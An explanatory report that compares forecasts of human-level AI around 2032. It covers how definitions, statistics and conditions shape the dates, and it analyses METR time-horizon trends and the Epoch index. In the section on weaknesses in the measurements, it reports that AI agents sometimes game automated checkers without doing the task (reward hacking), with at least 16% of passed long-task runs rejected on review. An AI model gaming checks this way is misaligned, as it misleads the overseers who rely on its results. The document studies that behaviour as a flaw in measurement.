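# Human-level AI by 2032: the arguments, the record of past forecasts, and why forecasters shade their dates later

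## What "strong AGI by 2032" means and who forecasts it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, unlike earlier systems, which each did one thing, such as playing chess or translating text. There is no agreed test for it. Some people apply the term to systems already on the market, while others reserve it for a machine that could take over every job in the economy. "Strong AGI" is one of the more demanding definitions and requires a single AI system to match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. A program that writes excellent software but cannot learn the routines of a new office would not qualify, and neither would a collection of separate programs that each cover one profession.

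Strong AGI by around 2032 is one forecast among many. Executives of AI companies give dates in interviews, and academic researchers answer surveys. Volunteers on forecasting websites enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. A few small research groups build numerical models of AI progress and revise their dates every few months. As of late 2026, the dates from all these forecasters range from 2027 to 2098, partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they are answering different questions under the label "AGI".

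"AGI" can be a useful term even though it is vague. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. From the valley the cloud has a clear edge, but hikers on the path see only a slowly thickening haze and cannot say at which step they entered it. Ord thinks the haze has already begun. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued the best current systems should count as AGI. He sets the bar higher but grants that this is debatable. The exact test used in a forecast therefore matters more as AGI gets closer, since two people looking at the same system may disagree about whether it qualifies.

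### Two questions on Metaculus

One of the most quoted public forecasts comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website where about 1,900 people have entered dates for the "first general AI system". To count, a single system must meet four conditions. A copy of the question on a play-money betting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets them out:

- The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test. The judges exchange text, images and audio files with it, and they ask deliberately difficult questions in order to unmask it as a machine.
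- Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it must assemble a model car comparable to a 1:8 scale kit of the Ferrari 312 T4 from about 2021.
- It must reach 90% average accuracy on a large set of exam questions from many fields, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled.
- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with only one answer per problem.

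The wording has changed. Manifold's version of the exam condition also requires at least 75% in every subject, but that minimum is missing from the March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

The system must also be "unified", so four specialised programs bundled together would not qualify. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the parts of the car while assembling them. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the conditions, even without a public test, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

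80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, finds this test both too strict and too loose as a measure of strong AGI. The model car makes it too strict because robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so a system might do most remote jobs, or help with scientific research, while still being unable to handle small plastic parts. The test is too loose because none of the four conditions involves long projects or original scientific insight, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to hold most remote jobs. The robotics requirement therefore makes the Metaculus date too late as an estimate of strong AGI, while the lack of long tasks makes it too early, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

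Metaculus also runs a question on the first "weakly general" AI system, which does not require a robot. An older copy of that page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four conditions. The system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition. It must score 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what pronouns refer to. It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. A typical college-educated person should find all of this easy, whereas the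 question on the first general system requires only that some humans can do each task.

In a copy of the site from late October 2026, Metaculus users' median date was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the first general system. A median date is the date by which a forecaster or crowd gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The dates are a little over three years apart because the two questions set different conditions. For the first general system, the middle half of the forecast, from the date with a 25% chance to the date with a 75% chance, runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

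For the weakly general system, the middle half of the crowd's forecast begins on 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy. The start can fall in the past because the question resolves to the day developers first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the judgement comes later. The crowd was in effect giving about a one-in-four chance that such a system had already been announced.

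As recently as March 2026, Metaculus forecasters estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. That estimate had been superseded by November 2026. For weakly general AI, the estimate was 23 June 2028 in a copy of the Metaculus page from June.

### "Every task" and "every occupation"

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys, questioning researchers who published at the leading machine-learning conferences four times since 2016. The surveys use two definitions of human-level AI, and the forecasts for the two are decades apart.

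Most people quote the definition of "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, defines it as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other definition is of "full automation of labour". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), their report on the 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues say this arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to leave aside occupations in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

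In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the respondents as a group put it two generations later. The gap was much smaller at the early end of the forecasts, where they gave a 10% chance to "every task" by 2027 and to "every occupation" by 2037. The wording made the most difference to the more distant dates, for which respondents had the least evidence.

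80,000 Hours offers two tentative explanations. Respondents may have pictured a world in which machines are better at everything but people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, for other reasons. Or they may not have thought about the questions carefully. In the first case, they must have overlooked the instruction about jobs that favour humans, which is possible in a long questionnaire. The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before asking 774 people for a date for full automation of all occupations, Grace and colleagues asked them about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. People who have just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a late date, and the "every task" wording doesn't prompt respondents to think of the hardest case.

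The 2023 answers contain a similar inconsistency. According to 80,000 Hours, respondents gave a 25% chance that AI could do "every task" by the early 2030s. Yet the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. "Every task" includes the work of an AI researcher, so the chance that AI can do that job should be at least as high as the chance that it can do every task.

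The effect also appeared in 2016, when the "every occupation" date was 122 years away and the "every task" date was 45 years away, and it appears again in the newest round. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the 50% dates as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. AI Impacts says it does not know why the difference is so large, but thinks the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

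The 2042 figure does summarize what researchers answered, but changing a few words in the question moves it by more than half a century, so it is weak evidence of when anything will happen. Such surveys are better for comparing answers to the same question, to see which researchers give earlier dates than others and whether the same people's dates have changed a year later.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It believes the sample contains too few researchers from leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at these venues. The survey therefore probably has the worst coverage of the people who see the newest systems most closely.

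### Tests that compare AI with workers

Other forecasters use a test closer to strong AGI, based on whether AI could do a professional's work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, repeatedly surveys the same group of AI experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

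Strictly speaking, that is the year by which the experts expect most members of the panel to agree that AGI exists. The Institute asks about future agreement because nothing can measure directly whether AGI exists. The method is sensible, but the forecasts are easily misreported. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, the Institute itself did this when it reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI at that time. An expert could think rapid progress very unlikely and still expect a fifth of the panel to choose that scenario. The Institute corrected its report.

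The AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes regular forecasts, uses tests based on a company's preferences. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the automated coder as its milestone, defined as AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The advantage over a benchmark score is that a company making this choice would have to weigh everything its programmers do, including work that no benchmark tests. The drawback is that no company will ever face this exact choice, so someone has to judge what it would have chosen.

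Three months later, the group forecast a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect it in 2027, mainly because of new evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. They separately forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Members of the group give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

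Of the group's milestones, only top-expert-dominating AI would have all the abilities of strong AGI, and it sets a higher bar, since strong AGI has to match people but need not beat the best of them. An automated coder might be useless as a lawyer. So might a superhuman AI researcher, although a company that had one could use it to develop the missing abilities. Reporting "superhuman AI researcher in 2027" as "AGI in 2027" therefore changes the forecast. The change is smaller than it might be because the group expects the two milestones close together, but that expectation depends on a contested claim about how fast AI could improve once it does its own research.

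The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's date of 2032 is for AI that can learn any white-collar job while doing it, as easily and quickly as a person does.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives this as 2028 or 2029. The article includes no test for checking his forecast later, but it reports that he expects AI to need better memory, more consistent reasoning and continual learning first. Continual learning means getting lastingly better at a job by doing it, as an employee does. These obstacles suggest that his bar is probably somewhere near strong AGI, though he could reasonably dispute that inference.

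Under a looser definition, AGI may already exist. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which makes about two thirds by the autumn of 2031. The sample is small, and an online poll by a news outlet is weak evidence about researchers in general. But it illustrates how much earlier the date can be when the definition requires "a wide range of tasks" rather than "every task" or "every occupation".

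### Median, mode and mean

Two forecasters who share a definition and every belief about the future can still name different years, because a forecast is a spread of probabilities and there are several ways to reduce that spread to a single year.

A forecaster's probabilities for the arrival date are usually lopsided. AI cannot reach human level before today, but it could take a very long time, so the probabilities peak fairly soon and then fall slowly over many decades. The lognormal distribution is a simple curve with this shape, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster's median wait is 6 years, and the natural logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation (sigma) of 0.8. One standard deviation then multiplies or divides the median by about 2.2, so roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 2.7 and 13.4 years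 from the start.

This forecaster could truthfully report any of these dates:

- The **mode** is the moment at which arrival is most likely, the peak of the curve. The formula is 6 × e^(−0.8²), or about 3.2 years, which falls in early 2030.
- The **median** has half of the probability on either side. It is 6 years by construction, which gives late 2032.
- The **mean** is the average of all possible waiting times, each weighted by its probability. The formula is 6 × e^(0.8²/2), or about 8.3 years, which falls in early 2035.

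The first and last dates are five years apart, even though they reflect the same belief, because the distribution has a long tail. A small chance of a wait of 30 or 40 years raises the average a lot and the median a little, but doesn't move the peak.

Under this forecast, the event has about a 21% chance of happening by the mode, in early 2030, and about a 66% chance by the mean, in early 2035. A forecaster who gives the mode as their date will therefore be too early about four times in five, even if the forecast is sound. The middle half of the forecast runs from about mid-2030 to early 2037. The median falls at the end of 2032, but the event has only about a 9% chance of happening during that year.

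Real forecasts look much like this. In Forethought, Ord reproduces an earlier forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures updates, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance for dates more than about 25 years away. Ord complains that any single year hides this spread. He adds that academics may intend a named year as a median, while most listeners take it as the date after which they can say the prediction failed.

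He would rather have forecasters state the range that holds 80% of their probability. For the lognormal example, that range is early 2029 to late 2043, which is more accurate than "2032" alone. Still, comparing forecasters requires a common number, and the median is the best candidate. Its meaning is plain, it does not depend on the exact length of the tail, and most sources that state probabilities report it.

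The 50% date in a group forecast may differ from the date a typical respondent would give. AI Impacts averages the respondents' probability curves and then finds the date at which the average reaches 50%. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which Ord also shows, individual curves varied widely around the average, so a date such as 2042 combines the views of people who expect human-level AI within a few years and people who don't expect it for centuries.

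### Conditions attached to a date

Many forecasts are conditional, and press reports tend to omit the conditions. Three conditions matter for the forecast dates current in late 2026.

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown" by governments or companies. The assumption matters because they call for an industry-wide pause in the same article. Someone who thought such a pause likely could accept their whole analysis and still expect a superhuman AI researcher years later.

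Suppose the lognormal example's median of late 2032 assumes no slowdown, and the forecaster also sees a 25% chance of a pause that would delay the event until 2040 or later. The chance of arrival by any given date before 2040 is then three quarters of what the curve shows. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the curve reaches two thirds, about 8.5 years after the start. This moves the overall median from late 2032 to mid-2035, and that shift of two and a half years is about as large as many of the differences between forecasters that people argue over.

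The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is conditional on most of its panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so their unconditional median would fall some years after 2050. This calculation is only approximate, because the figures are medians of answers to two questions. The condition makes the date look earlier than the panel's overall view, as the no-slowdown condition does for AI Futures.

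AI Impacts' 2023 forecast had a milder condition: it assumed that science continues without disruption, which excludes a war or depression that stops research. Metaculus attaches no condition. Its users have to account for pauses, wars and everything else in their dates, so a Metaculus date should be somewhat later than a conditional date from a forecaster with the same view of the technology.

### The dates in late 2026

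The table gives the newest dates from each group. Unless it states otherwise, each date is a median.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date | When given | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
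| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI: four tests, no robot | September 2027 | October 2026 | None |
| Demis Hassabis (Tom's Guide) | AGI, no test given | 2028 or 2029 (not stated as a median) | October 2026 | None stated |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system": four tests, one with a robot | November 2030 | October 2026 | None |
| Toby Ord (Forethought) | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 2026 | None stated |
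| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | December 2024 | Science continues without disruption (2023 wording) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | April–May 2026 | Arrival before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey (Portfolio) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | December 2024 | Science continues without disruption (2023 wording) |

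As of November 2026, 2032 falls between the early and late forecasts. The company leader, the modelling group and, since the autumn, the Metaculus crowd give earlier dates, with Metaculus about two years earlier. Patel's date is 2032 itself. Ord's is six years later, the published researchers' "every task" date is about ten years later, and the Institute's experts' date is at least ten years later. Press reports that place Kokotajlo at 2034 are out of date. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and he and the rest of his group have since moved their forecasts earlier.

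Part of the gap comes from the ages of the forecasts. The AI Impacts answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and the Institute questioned its panel in the spring of 2026, before the events that moved the Metaculus and AI Futures forecasts in the autumn. Both groups would probably give earlier dates today, since every group's forecasts have moved earlier in recent years, but nobody knows how much earlier.

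According to 80,000 Hours, each group also has a reason for leaning one way. Company leaders see the next generation of systems first, but they have products to promote and money to raise. Published researchers know the technology, although a specialist in one type of algorithm has no special skill in predicting the whole field. Metaculus users have practice in forecasting and seem unusually interested in AI. The superforecasters, people selected for unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, know less about AI than the other groups. Their skill at predicting political events a year or two ahead may not carry over to predicting a new technology decades ahead.

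Differences between forecasters can matter as much as differences in how the question is worded. In a 2022 study, 33 superforecasters used the same definition as Metaculus and gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, used that definition and gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, which explains some of the 18-year difference, but probably not all of it.

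Top-expert-dominating AI and the Institute's definition are the entries in the table closest to strong AGI. Both cover practically all cognitive work. The AI Futures test is harder, since AI has to beat the very best experts, while the Institute only requires it to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. Yet AI Futures gives roughly even odds before 2028, while the median of the Institute's panel is 2050. The definitions therefore can't explain why the panel's date is later. The conditions can't either, because both make the stated date earlier. The remaining disagreement, of more than twenty years, is about how fast AI will improve.

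## The argument from capability trends

The main argument for human-level AI by the early 2030s extends a trend. For years AI systems have been completing longer and harder tasks. If they keep improving at anything like the same rate, they will be able to finish projects that take a person a full working year at some point between 2028 and 2032. The argument has four premises:

1. Measured capability has grown steadily for years.
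2. The methods that produced this growth still work, and will keep working for long enough.
3. The trend, extended, reaches human-level work by the early 2030s.
4. The tasks that researchers measure are a fair stand-in for the rest of cognitive work.

Most people accept that the scores have risen. They disagree about how long the rise can last and, above all, about whether success at test tasks is good evidence that AI can do jobs.

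### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence of steady growth comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Ordinary benchmarks are poor for tracking progress over time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon master each benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder test whose scores are not comparable. METR avoids this by measuring every task's difficulty in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it.

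*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful professionals' times. These lengths range from seconds to many hours. For example, a specialist takes about eight hours to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip. METR then has an AI agent, a model connected to software tools, attempt each task six times, and a program checks the results.

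The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length. If t is the length of the task, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent is as likely to succeed as to fail, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model on METR's chart in May 2026, the two values were about 16 hours and 3.1 hours. They imply a β of about 0.85, so the model's odds of success fell by a factor of 1.8 each time the task length doubled.

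A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. For example, METR then put the horizon of an agent built on GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, that agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

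The growth has been very fast. The table gives rounded values from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and adds METR's figure for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
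| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Later data favour the faster rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of four months and Lifland on four and a half. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

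### What has driven the growth

A trend line alone is no reason to expect the trend to continue. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, tried to provide a reason by identifying four drivers of the recent gains and asking how much further each could go.

The oldest is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from trillions of examples and adjusts its internal settings after each attempt. Developers had been increasing the computing power used for training more than fourfold a year, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Together, these increased "effective compute" 12-fold a year. Todd estimated that it grew 300,000-fold between GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4. He expected another increase of that size by about 2028.

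Developers then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to reason. They gave a model problems with checkable answers, such as maths puzzles, let it write out its reasoning, and adjusted it to favour reasoning that led to the right answer. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a set of science questions written to be too hard for non-specialists. OpenAI's o1, which was trained this way, scored 70% in late 2024, about the same as people with a PhD in the subject. Todd saw a lot of room for growth, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million on this stage of training for a model similar to o1, and the largest companies could afford a thousand times as much.

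Better reasoning also made longer thinking worthwhile. Older models drifted off topic or piled up mistakes after the equivalent of about a minute, by Todd's estimate, while o1 could use about an hour. The last driver is agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model a memory and tools and lets it act, look at the result and revise its plan.

Scaffolded agents depend heavily on reliability. If every error is fatal, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 82% of the time. The number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is its chance of getting each step right. That is about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so steady improvement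 in per-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

Todd argued that all four drivers would continue until 2028 and perhaps until 2032, when money, chips and electricity would probably start to limit them. The first part has held up so far. The longest 50% horizon rose from about an hour when he wrote to at least 16 hours fourteen months later. That growth doesn't show which driver was responsible, or whether the easiest gains are already gone.

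### Extending the trend to a working year

Strong AGI has no official task length. A working year of about 2,000 hours is a reasonable substitute, because a system that could complete a coherent year-long project would have to plan, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes much as an employee does. If today's horizon is h hours, reaching 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000/h) doublings.

AI that can complete 16-hour tasks with 50% success would need about 7 more doublings to reach tasks of about 2,000 hours. Counting from May 2026, it would get there in September 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in mid-2030 if each takes seven. At 80% success, the starting point is 3.1 hours, so reaching 2,000 hours would take about 9.3 doublings, until mid-2029 at the four-month rate or late 2031 at the seven-month rate.

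If the bar is a working year, only the slower trend combined with the stricter success rate gives a date close to 2032. On the recent trend, even the stricter rate gives 2029. A forecaster who accepts all four premises and still says 2032 has already allowed for some slowdown from the recent pace. The late-2031 result also makes the second premise harder to accept, because Todd's drivers would have to last almost to the end of the period in which he called their continuation only possible.

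The choice of a working year is somewhat arbitrary, and the next table shows how much depends on it.

| Task length at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | About January 2030 | September 2032 |

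Kokotajlo has used two of these bars. Early in 2026 he cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the trend stays steady, this change brings the date forward by six to eleven months. He and his co-authors concede that the bar is a guess. In August Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. One difficulty is that METR counts only work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task. Many jobs may contain few tasks longer than a month by this measure. If so, a bar of one working year is too strict for them.

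The doubling time matters more than the bar, and there are good arguments that it could get shorter or longer. The seven-month trend already looks too slow. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the long-run trend pointed to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours by May. The faster pace could still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, attributes it to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning by a thousand only if that spending starts small.

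Others think the trend is faster than exponential. They reason that a person who can run a two-year project needs few new skills to run a four-year one, so later doublings should be easier than earlier ones. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. But that test covered models only up to early 2025, before most of the fast growth.

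The date depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up or slow down. If every doubling takes four months, the 80% horizon reaches a working year in June 2029. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in June 2028 and becomes infinite in the autumn of 2029. If each later one takes 10% more time instead, the horizon reaches a working year in early 2031. Kokotajlo's April 2026 median for an automated coder was mid-2028, about a year before a steady four-month trend reaches his own threshold. His forecast must therefore include some acceleration, partly because he expects AI to speed up its own development.

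### Weaknesses in the measurements

The growth is too large to be an artefact. A rise from 30 seconds to 16 hours is nearly 11 doublings, and no plausible scoring error would remove most of them. The most recent values are less reliable, and every extrapolation starts from them.

METR's test suite has few long tasks. According to METR (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the human times for all but five of those are estimates. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, few remain that can locate its limit. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. That range alone adds 15 months of uncertainty about the date if the horizon doubles every four months, and more than two years if it doubles every seven. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has publicly stressed how large the noise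 is. METR now marks all values above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

With so little data at the top, the estimates become sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one error in the curve-fitting lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

Cheating is another source of error. Agents sometimes satisfy the checking program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs and has people review them. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the checking program had passed. If a model appears to succeed half the time and 16% of its successes are void, its true success rate is 42%. On the curve for Mythos Preview, that would cut a 16-hour horizon to about 11 hours. This reduction is about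 half a doubling and would move the forecast date by two to four months, so cheating at this rate affects the ranking of individual models more than the forecast. It would matter much more if it became more common with each generation of models, because some of the apparent improvement would then come from increased cheating.

Critics also dispute the human times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, drawn largely from its own circles. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long, because the testers lacked the background knowledge of someone who does that work every day. This kind of error shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If people familiar with the work would be ten times as fast, every horizon is ten times too long, and the extrapolated date moves later by 3.3 doublings, which is between one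 and two years.

An uneven relation between human time and difficulty for an AI would be more serious, because it would distort the slope of the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This discounts some of the progress between GPT-4 and o1, but not what came later, because the relation is close to even outside that range. The horizon doubled about every three and a half months from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, all in the range where Fithian finds the measure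 sound.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the result on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

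### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second series makes the argument less dependent on the quirks of one test suite. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has also risen steadily for years. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports, as a rule of thumb, that five extra ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured. By this rule, a constant yearly gain in ECI points corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

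The rule gives a rough estimate for autumn 2026, when METR's original suite no longer gave usable values. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's systems by October. Compared with METR's 3.1 hours in May, that is one and a half doublings in five months. Naam himself puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours, and from that starting point the increase is a little over one doubling. Neither comparison suggests that growth on benchmarks had slowed. But nobody measured the nine hours directly, and the rule may not hold for models stronger than the ones it was derived from.

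Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index. METR examined it during an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

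This is the strongest sign since September that the trend is bending upwards, but it comes from one company. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which a company can do without the best systems anywhere improving faster. The evidence also depends heavily on models the public cannot use. Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could support a different story, in which progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

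The ECI can't show whether test tasks represent other work, because it is built from benchmarks, which mostly consist of problems with checkable answers.

### From test tasks to jobs

METR does not claim that an eight-hour horizon would let AI take over jobs with eight-hour days. Its tasks come with complete instructions and need no knowledge of an organisation's history, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. Witkin cites other differences from real work that METR itself lists: a program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when an automatic test did.

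Todd thinks the strongest case against his own conclusion is that reinforcement learning needs answers that can be checked quickly, which ill-defined work that takes months rarely provides. AI could therefore become superhuman at well-defined problems but stay mediocre at deciding which problems to work on. He replies that longer horizons already require more context and abstraction, and that people can usually divide a long task into shorter ones.

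Direct evidence on this has come from inside AI companies since September 2026. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed its researchers' real tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

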